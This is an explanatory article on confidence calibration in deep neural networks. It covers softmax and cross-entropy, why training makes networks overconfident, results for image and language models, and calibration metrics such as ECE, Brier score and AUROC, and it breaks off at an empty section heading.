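# Confidence calibration of deep neural networks, and mutual learning as a way to improve accuracy and calibration together

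## What confidence calibration is, and why it matters where errors cause harm

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, scans or pieces of text, into a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Along with the class it picks, such a network outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the pick is to be right. Confidence calibration is how closely this number matches how often the network is right. For example, if a network is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes at confidence 0.8 are right.

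Accuracy is separate from calibration. A network can be right 90% of the time and still assign 0.99 confidence to nearly every prediction, including its errors. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving Accuracy and Calibration via Differentiated Deep Mutual Learning* that accuracy alone is not enough in safety-critical applications, and that networks trained in the usual way tend to be overconfident, meaning their predictions are correct less often than their confidence implies. They add that the known remedies often reduce accuracy or require more computing time. To improve accuracy and calibration together, they use a form of mutual learning, in which two or more networks train at the same time and each partly learns to match the others' predictions. Judging whether this works, and whether a simpler method would do as well, first requires knowing exactly what calibration is and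 what it is useful for.

### From an image to a confidence

A network might classify chest X-rays as pneumonia, healthy or tumour. It takes in an image as a grid of brightness values, passes it through its layers and outputs three raw scores, one per class. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, including negative ones. Suppose they are 3, 1 and 0 (all figures in this example are made up).

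The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes the scores sum to 1. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $K$ for the number of classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

| Class | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
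| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Healthy | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 2.17 |
| Tumour | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here pneumonia, and the confidence is that largest probability, 0.84.

Nothing in the softmax formula ties 0.84 to how often the network is right. Multiplying all three logits by 3, to get 9, 3 and 0, raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.997. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the prediction, so doing this for every image would raise the network's confidence without changing its accuracy. Accuracy therefore doesn't constrain the overall size of the logits. In practice, the training loss determines it.

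### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. Write $y_j = 1$ for the correct class and $y_j = 0$ for the others. Then the loss on one image is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j \ln s_j = -\ln s_{\text{correct}},$$

since only the term for the correct class survives. The last column of the table gives the three possible values for the X-ray. If the patient has pneumonia the loss is small, and if the patient has a tumour, to which the network gave 0.04, the loss is almost nineteen times as large. It grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The average of this loss over test data is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL.

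On a single image, cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network gives the correct class. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with three classes to show why the loss nevertheless rewards correct probabilities. To adapt it to the X-rays, suppose that among scans of a certain appearance 80% show pneumonia, 20% are healthy and none shows a tumour. One network gives every such scan the probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) for these classes respectively, and another gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). On a scan with pneumonia both have the same loss, $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. On a healthy scan the second network has the higher loss, because it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.1. Averaged over all the scans, the first network's loss is 0.50 and the second's is 0.64.

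The difference, 0.14, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the true frequencies and the second network's probabilities. For two distributions $q$ and $s$ over the same classes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, s) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j \ln \frac{q_j}{s_j},$$

where a class with $q_j = 0$ adds nothing. With $q = (0.8, 0.2, 0.0)$ and $s = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ only the middle class contributes, and $0.2 \ln 2 \approx 0.14$. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. It also depends on the order. Swap $q$ and $s$ in this example and the result is infinite, because one distribution then gives 0.1 to a class that the other rules out. That matters for mutual learning, where the two distributions come from two networks and neither of them is the truth.

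Average cross-entropy over a population is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so a network that reached this minimum on new data would be calibrated.

### The definition, and what it leaves open

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

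If a model is perfectly calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Guo and colleagues note that no practical system achieves perfect calibration. They add that we can't compute accuracy at an exact confidence value from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The most common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), is based on this comparison.

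The condition applies to groups of predictions, so it can't be used to judge a single one. Silva Filho and colleagues quote an explanation from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, that if the forecast gave an 80% chance of rain and your garden stayed dry, the forecast was not wrong, because an 80% chance does not mean rain is certain. Checking whether 80% was the right figure requires a long run of days with the same forecast.

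Two calibrated predictors can therefore disagree about the same case. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of two calibrated forecasters, one predicting a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and the other 30%. The forecasts don't contradict each other, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. Similarly, calibration does not determine a single probability that a particular patient's scan shows a tumour.

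A predictor that has learnt nothing can also be perfectly calibrated. If 70% of all scans are healthy, a program that ignores the image and answers "healthy, 0.7" every time meets the definition. Gopalan and Hu give this as the first limitation of calibration. The second is that the guarantee holds on average over the whole population, so a disease-risk predictor can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. Suppose 1,000 scans all have confidence 0.98 and the network gets 20 of them wrong, as calibration requires. If 15 of those errors fall on 50 patients who once had lung surgery, the network is right about these patients only 70% of the time, and about everyone else more than 99% of the time.

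The definition above also covers only the top class. The two earlier networks, which gave (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), both predict pneumonia at 0.8 and are right in 80% of cases, so both satisfy it. But the second gives the healthy class half the probability it should, and gives tumour a probability of 0.1 when it should be 0. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that later authors have not always noticed how much weaker this top-class condition is than one on the probabilities of all classes.

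### What a wrong confidence costs

The practical use of a confidence is to decide when to rely on it. Suppose a hospital can either accept the network's output or send the scan to a radiologist. A review costs 1 unit. An error that nobody notices costs 50. At confidence $p$, a calibrated network is wrong with probability $1 - p$, so accepting its output costs $50(1 - p)$ on average, and this is less than the cost of a review only if

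$$p > 1 - \tfrac{1}{50} = 0.98.$$

The X-ray at 0.84 goes to the radiologist, since accepting the output would cost about 8. (The sum supposes a radiologist who never errs, which is generous.)

Now suppose 1,000 scans come in at 0.98 or more. If the network is calibrated, at most 20 of the outputs should be wrong, and the errors should cost at most 1,000 units, the same as reviewing every scan. If cases at this confidence are in fact right only 90% of the time, 100 are wrong and the errors cost 5,000 units, so the hospital would have done far better without the network. The hospital would not discover the problem in its daily work, because the example assumes that nobody notices these errors.

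Underconfidence is less serious, because it wastes the radiologist's time but harms no patient. If the model is right on 99.5% of the scans where its confidence is 0.95, the rule still sends those scans to review. Each review is a loss of 1, when accepting the output would have an expected loss of 0.25.

The rule goes back to Chow (1957), who treated machine reading of characters as a statistical decision in which the machine may decline to answer, and sought the system with the lowest expected cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states what is now called Chow's rule: decline whenever the largest class probability is at most $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. In the hospital example, $c = 1/50$. The rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities, but a network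 only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which includes tests on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

Calibration justifies using the estimated probability in place of the true one. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves this for a predictor whose whole set of class probabilities is calibrated. Acting on these probabilities as if they were true is then the best policy among those that use only the prediction, and the expected loss computed from them equals the actual average loss. For the hospital's rule, the confidence alone is enough because the loss depends only on whether the top class is right. If missing a tumour were worse than missing a pneumonia, the probabilities of all three classes would have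 to be calibrated.

The program that always answers "healthy, 0.7" never reaches 0.98, so the rule sends every scan to the radiologist, which costs the same as having no program. Calibration keeps the network's errors from costing more, on average, than its confidences imply, but any savings must come from its ability to tell scans apart. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that predictions become useful as finite sets that satisfy a form of calibration. The hospital's costs are a simple example. If it accepts 1,000 outputs with an average confidence of 0.99, and 990 are right, the ten errors cost 500 units, as the confidences implied, whichever scans they fall on.

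Calibrated probabilities seem unnecessary when the costs of errors and of abstaining are fixed. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that Chow's rule needs only the predicted class and which side of the threshold the true probability lies on, so with $c = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They therefore train classifiers to make that decision directly, without estimating probabilities. But costs and class proportions can change. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that a miscalibrated score then needs a new search for the best threshold each time, whereas with a calibrated score the user can calculate the threshold from the new costs. For instance, if a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, the user raises the alarm when the probability is above 0.8.

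Guo and colleagues write that an automated medical system should pass control to a human doctor when its diagnosis network has low confidence. If the network misses a disease on a scan but gives its answer a confidence of 0.99, the system does not pass the case to a doctor, and the patient goes home undiagnosed.

According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the US safety regulator NHTSA has stepped up its investigation of Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system because of nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In these crashes, the component that should warn the driver of fog, glare or dust did so too late or not at all. They show how a handover to a human fails when a system does not detect that it has become unreliable, although they do not measure calibration.

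### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The idea of calibration comes from meteorology. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and listed how often it rained for each group. Most of the forecasts were a little too low. For example, it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. In 1950 Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that forecasters cannot improve by reporting probabilities they don't believe. DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that scores of this kind in general split into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, which is how well the probabilities separate cases with different outcomes.

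In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

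## Why accurate networks can state the wrong confidence

A more accurate network can be worse calibrated than a less accurate one, as the ResNet was compared with LeNet. For example, a network might be right on 95% of new scans but always give its prediction a confidence of 0.999. That confidence implies one error in 1,000 scans, but the network would make 50. A second network might be right on only 70% of scans and always give a confidence of 0.70. It would make 300 errors in 1,000 scans, which matches its stated confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated.

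Under the hospital's rule, the less accurate network costs less, because reviewing all its scans costs 1,000 units, while the first network's 50 unnoticed errors cost 2,500. Changing each of the first network's confidences from 0.999 to 0.95 would calibrate it without changing its 95% accuracy.

Average cross-entropy over a population is lowest at the true probabilities, so minimising it would lead a network to state 0.95 when that is the true probability. But training minimises the loss on a fixed set of examples, and a large network can classify nearly all of those correctly. For the correctly classified examples, raising the confidence even beyond 0.999 still lowers the loss.

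### How training inflates the logits

Suppose there are two classes, and let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the predicted class's logit exceeds the other logit. The softmax gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ if the prediction is right and $m+\ln(1+e^{-m})$ if it is wrong.

| Margin | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss if right 95% of the time |
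| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.227 |
| 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.218 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 | 0.400 |

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the training loss depends only on the "loss if right" column, and this loss keeps falling as the margin grows. It falls at a rate equal to one minus the confidence, so the rate becomes small but never reaches zero. Larger margins would raise the loss on a misclassified example, but none remain in the training set.

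New data does contain some. If the network is right on 95% of new examples, its average loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$. This number is the log-odds of being right. At a margin of 8 the average loss is twice as high, although every prediction is the same. (The calculation treats all new examples as equally hard. In practice the appropriate margin is larger for a clear image than for a blurred one.)

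Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linear classifiers, which compute their scores as weighted sums of the inputs, this growth has no limit. They studied gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, on training data that a linear classifier can separate without error. In that case no finite weights minimise the loss. After $t$ steps the weights are

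$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in the direction that separates the two classes with the widest gap, and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The margins of the training examples nearest the boundary therefore grow roughly as $\ln t$, and each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to them.

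For such a classifier, the direction of the weights determines the predicted class, and their length affects only the confidence. During training, the direction very slowly approaches the one that gives the widest gap between classes. Soudry and colleagues point out that this can explain why classifiers keep improving long after they make no training errors, even as the loss rises on validation data, which training does not use. So it can make sense to keep training past the point where the probabilities are best.

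The theorem assumes that nothing in training penalises large weights. Soudry and colleagues extend it to more than two classes and, under restrictive conditions, to a single layer of a deep network, but not to a whole deep network.

### The same growth in a deep network

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it for 350 epochs (passes through the training set) and divided the step size by ten after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. After epoch 150, both the NLL and the ECE on test images rose markedly.

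The rise in NLL came only from the misclassified test images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. In both groups the probabilities became more concentrated on a single class, so the network grew more confident in both its wrong and right answers. A few errors can dominate the average loss because, as the table above shows, increasing the margin from 4 to 8 lowers the loss on a right answer by 0.018 but raises the loss on a wrong one by almost 4.

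Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to growing weights. To check this, they trained three more networks with focal loss, which puts less emphasis on examples that the network already classifies confidently. Early in training, the cross-entropy network had smaller last-layer weights than the focal-loss networks. Its weights became larger than theirs between epochs 150 and 250, the same period in which its calibration began to deteriorate. The timing fits their explanation but can't prove that the weights were the cause.

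Stopping training early can improve calibration but reduce accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues selected the version of the cross-entropy network with the lowest ECE on validation data, its test ECE improved, but its test error was significantly higher.

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, also trace much of the problem to the last layer. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and found it overconfident. They then froze every layer except the last, which they retrained for a few epochs, switching off a random selection of its weights in each. Calibration improved and accuracy held up, so the features the network had already learned were evidently compatible with better confidence estimates.

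### What Guo and colleagues found in 2017

Guo and colleagues had already linked overconfidence to this kind of overfitting, and they looked for design choices that made it worse. On CIFAR-100, they trained ResNets of increasing depth, and then 14-layer ResNets with increasing numbers of filters per layer. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated, and ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, although larger networks can have lower error. They explain, as above, that after a network classifies almost all training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence, and a larger network can lower it more.

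Weight decay counters this growth directly by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. When Guo and colleagues increased the weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. Developers who tune for accuracy alone would therefore choose too little weight decay for good calibration. The top models of 2015 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, all used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier years.

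Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both low and high learning rates. Guo and colleagues write that it is difficult to pinpoint how batch normalisation affects the network's final predictions.

Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer ResNet through its training on CIFAR-100. Test error and test NLL both dropped sharply when they reduced the learning rate at epoch 250. The NLL then rose while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They conclude that the network gained accuracy in exchange for worse probabilities. One would expect this if the direction of the weights was still improving while their length was already too great, although the theorem of Soudry and colleagues does not cover such a network.

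Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. They tested convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, so their results don't show whether other designs would behave the same way.

### Newer image models do not follow one trend

Greater size and accuracy have not always brought greater overconfidence since 2017. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families, each containing one design in several sizes. Some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. These included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies an architecture developed for language to pieces of an image, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions. Both remained better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling, which corrects a network's overall confidence by dividing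 its logits by one fitted number.

Within most families, however, larger models had both higher accuracy and higher calibration error. The pattern that Guo and colleagues saw therefore persisted, but differences between families outweighed it. At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, which are ResNets trained first on a large image collection (pretraining) and then on ImageNet. Changing a BiT model's size could not close the gap.

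The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For a small BiT model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. More data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining on the same data made models more accurate but worse calibrated, much as the logit argument would suggest. Because neither size nor pretraining fully explained the difference, Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture plays a major part.

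They also compared a more accurate model with a better calibrated one. One BiT model had an error rate 0.08 lower than another's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. In a system that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty when the system declined at most 70% of the images. But this comparison fixes the share of images that the system declines. If a network's confidences are all too high but in the right order, the system declines the same images as it would with correct confidences, so the inflation doesn't affect the result. The hospital's rule uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.98, so the same inflation is harmful there.

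A later comparison found the opposite error. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three established image models, including a ResNet and a ViT, and three more recent ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet, the recent models were more accurate but underconfident.

| Model on ImageNet | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
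| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE of 0.094 implies an average confidence of about 77%, compared with an accuracy of 86%. Correcting its confidences with a single fitted number removed more than four fifths of this error, so most of it was a uniform shortfall. After the correction, ConvNeXt was better calibrated than ViT, which is evidence against any simple rule that convolutional networks are worse calibrated.

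The cause of the underconfidence is unknown. Hekler and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including architecture, pretraining data and training methods such as data augmentation (altering the training images), but did not try to separate their effects. Augmentation could matter because the logit argument relies on training labels that give one class a probability of 1. Mixup, a form of augmentation, blends two images and their labels, so a target might be 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for another. With two classes, the loss on that example is lowest at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and a larger margin raises it. Ni and colleagues note that mixup tends to produce underconfident networks.

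Underconfidence can also make a model look better calibrated when its inputs get harder. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs collected by the original's procedure, accuracy fell for all the models. The ECE of the established models rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037. Hekler and colleagues explain that a distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels any initial underconfidence. This accounts for some of the drop in the recent models' ECE.

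The ImageNet results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues further trained four of the models on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, with 780 to about 109,000 images per dataset. On all four datasets, the convolutional models, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT. The main comparison covered only six models, too few to show how image classifiers behave in general, but the results give a hospital good reason to measure calibration on its own kind of scans.

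Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are consistently overconfident in recent tests. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) covers three model families, InternVL3, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, on three sets of medical questions. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in every condition, and larger models did no better. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) examines the confidence that models state in their answers. The ECE was above 0.25 in most settings for models trained to follow instructions and for models that reason in text, though models trained for visual reasoning did better. Because these models write out their answers, their overconfidence may come less from how they process images than from how developers train language models.

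### Language models

A base language model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, using cross-entropy loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Many models further trained to follow instructions were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

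Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining with cross-entropy should produce calibration. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering the probability of its favoured answer on those questions would reduce its loss, and if that adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. The argument concerns loss on data outside the training set, so it doesn't imply good calibration for the ResNet of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose test loss rose while its training loss fell. It also requires that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This condition often fails when base models work through mathematics problems step by step, and their confidence on such problems was too low.

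Training after this stage often uses a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. The base version and one trained further on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than one that was also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, damage calibration even when accuracy improves.

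Many reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that a lucky guess then earns the same reward as a well-founded answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with problems from a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during this training. Its accuracy improved, but the part of its ECE due to overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. They prove that the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct answer, so this objective, like cross-entropy on a training set without errors, favours ever greater confidence.

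In these tests, two earlier methods that added a calibration term to the reward improved calibration but gave noticeably lower accuracy than the plain reward. Ma and colleagues argue that when an overconfident model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, changes that increase accuracy tend to worsen calibration. They therefore had the model write its confidence after its answer, and trained the answer and the confidence with separate rewards. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of the plain reward and reduced the ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

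## How calibration is measured, and how far the measurements can be trusted

Ma and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.128, which means that stated confidence and actual accuracy differ by about 13 percentage points on average. ECE depends on the model, how the researcher groups the predictions, and how many predictions there are. The last two matter little when the error is as large as 0.128, but they can decide which of two methods looks better calibrated when errors are near 0.01.

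### From 100 predictions to one number

Suppose a network classifies 100 test images and its confidences fall into three groups, or bins (the figures are made up).

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 24 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Low | 10 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.40 | +0.15 |

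A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. For a calibrated network, every point lies on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The high bin lies below the diagonal because the network is overconfident there, and the middle bin lies slightly above it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. Here the low bin is furthest from the diagonal but holds only a tenth of the predictions. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams to the tables that meteorologists such as Hallenbeck made of their forecasts.

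The ECE takes this into account by weighting each gap by the size of its bin. If $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $m$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \bigr|.$$

In the example this is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.09$.

Over all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.79, a gap of 0.06. This gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the middle bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. The ECE prevents this offsetting by adding absolute values, but the total no longer shows the direction of the errors. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In the example, overconfidence accounts for 0.075 of the ECE and underconfidence for 0.015.

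The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But it can depend on very few predictions. If the network had correctly classified one more of the ten images in the low bin, the gap there would have been 0.05 and the MCE would have dropped to 0.10.

All of these figures are sample estimates of the true calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy that one would find with unlimited test data and without bins. For this reason, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated".

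### Equal-mass bins and classwise-ECE

Most researchers use 15 bins of equal width. With an accurate network, most predictions then land in the top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1, and the ECE averages confidences of 0.94 and 0.999 together. Equal-mass bins, also called adaptive bins, avoid this because they are narrow where predictions are dense. To make them, the researcher sorts the predictions by confidence and divides them into equal groups, of about 667 each for 10,000 images and 15 bins.

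Both versions use only the confidence in the predicted class. Classwise-ECE covers the other classes too. For each class $k$, it bins all the predictions by the probability $s_k$ they give to that class, and compares the average of $s_k$ in each bin with how often $k$ is the correct class. It then averages over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{classwise-ECE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{m} \frac{n_{m,k}}{N} \, \bigl| \text{frequency}_{m,k} - \text{average } s_{m,k} \bigr|.$$

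The earlier network predicted (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) where the true frequencies were (0.8, 0.2, 0.0). Its ECE is zero, but its classwise gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which average to a classwise-ECE of about 0.067.

The classwise figure becomes very small when there are many classes, because most class probabilities and their gaps from the observed frequencies are close to zero. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 5.95% and a classwise figure of 0.22% for a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100.

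ECE and classwise-ECE can disagree badly. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, a network trained with LogitNorm, a loss that fixes the length of the logit vector, has the highest ECE (67.8%) and the lowest classwise-ECE (0.04%). The bins probably explain this. The network's accuracy is 69.9%, so its average confidence can only be about 2%, and nearly all the class probabilities fall into the first of the 15 bins, below 0.067. In that bin each class has an average probability of about 1% and is correct for 1% of the images, so the gap between them is almost zero. Equal-mass bins separate the larger probabilities from the smaller ones even when all of them are tiny, and with these bins the same network has the highest error in the comparison.

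### Proper scores and refinement

Cross-entropy and Brier's score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that nobody can lower their expected loss by stating anything other than the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between probabilities and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (s_j - y_j)^2.$$

For the X-ray with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the Brier score is 0.04 if the patient has pneumonia and 1.64 if the patient has a tumour. The Brier score can't exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

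The split into calibration and refinement that DeGroot and Fienberg described is simplest to work out if the only outcome is whether the prediction is right, so that the Brier score is $(p-1)^2$ for a right answer at confidence $p$ and $p^2$ for a wrong one. Suppose also that all the predictions in a bin have exactly the same confidence $p_m$, and let $a_m$ be their accuracy. The average score is then

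$$\underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(p_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} a_m(1-a_m)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

For the 100 predictions, calibration loss contributes 0.0090 and refinement loss contributes 0.1485. Lower is better for both. Refinement loss is zero only if the predictions in each bin are all correct or all wrong, which means confidence separates the correct predictions from the errors.

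The next table compares the network's confidences with two alternatives: replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, and giving every prediction a confidence of 0.79, the overall accuracy.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier: calibration | Brier: refinement | Brier: total | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.0090 | 0.1485 | 0.1575 | 0.520 |
| 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.1485 | 0.1485 | 0.471 |
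| 0.79 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.1659 | 0.514 |

The ECE is zero for both alternatives, although the constant 0.79 doesn't help in deciding which images a person should check. The Brier score and the NLL are both lowest for the bin accuracies, but the original confidences have a lower Brier score than the constant and a higher NLL. The nine errors at confidence 0.95 have a cross-entropy loss of about 3 each and make up half of the network's total. So proper scores can rank two imperfect sets of confidences differently, even though all of them are lowest for the true probabilities.

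Correcting the confidences removed the calibration loss and left the refinement loss at 0.1485. Berta and colleagues explain that, in general, the calibration part of a proper score is how much the best possible correction of the model's outputs would lower the loss. Better refinement has to come from the network itself. If a training method improves only calibration, a correction after training might therefore work as well.

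Many papers measure refinement by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. The 100 predictions give 0.64, and the constant confidence gives 0.5, which is no better than chance. Unlike the refinement loss, the AUROC does not depend directly on accuracy.

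Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021) used the AUROC in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* to show that better calibration can come with worse refinement. They trained a 16-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 in several ways, three times each. Label smoothing, which trains towards targets a little below 1, cut the ECE from 19.1% to 5.8% but lowered the AUROC from 85.2% to 81.5%. A loss designed to rank correct predictions above errors raised the AUROC to 88.1% and lowered the ECE to 12.5%, but slightly reduced accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that many calibration methods lower all the confidences, including those of correct predictions.

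They also derive a linear relation in which a higher AUROC implies a lower ECE. The derivation is weak because it assumes a single bin, for which the ECE is average confidence minus accuracy. Shuffling the confidences among the predictions would change the AUROC but not the average confidence or the accuracy, so the ECE would stay the same.

### Bins, subgroups and useless networks

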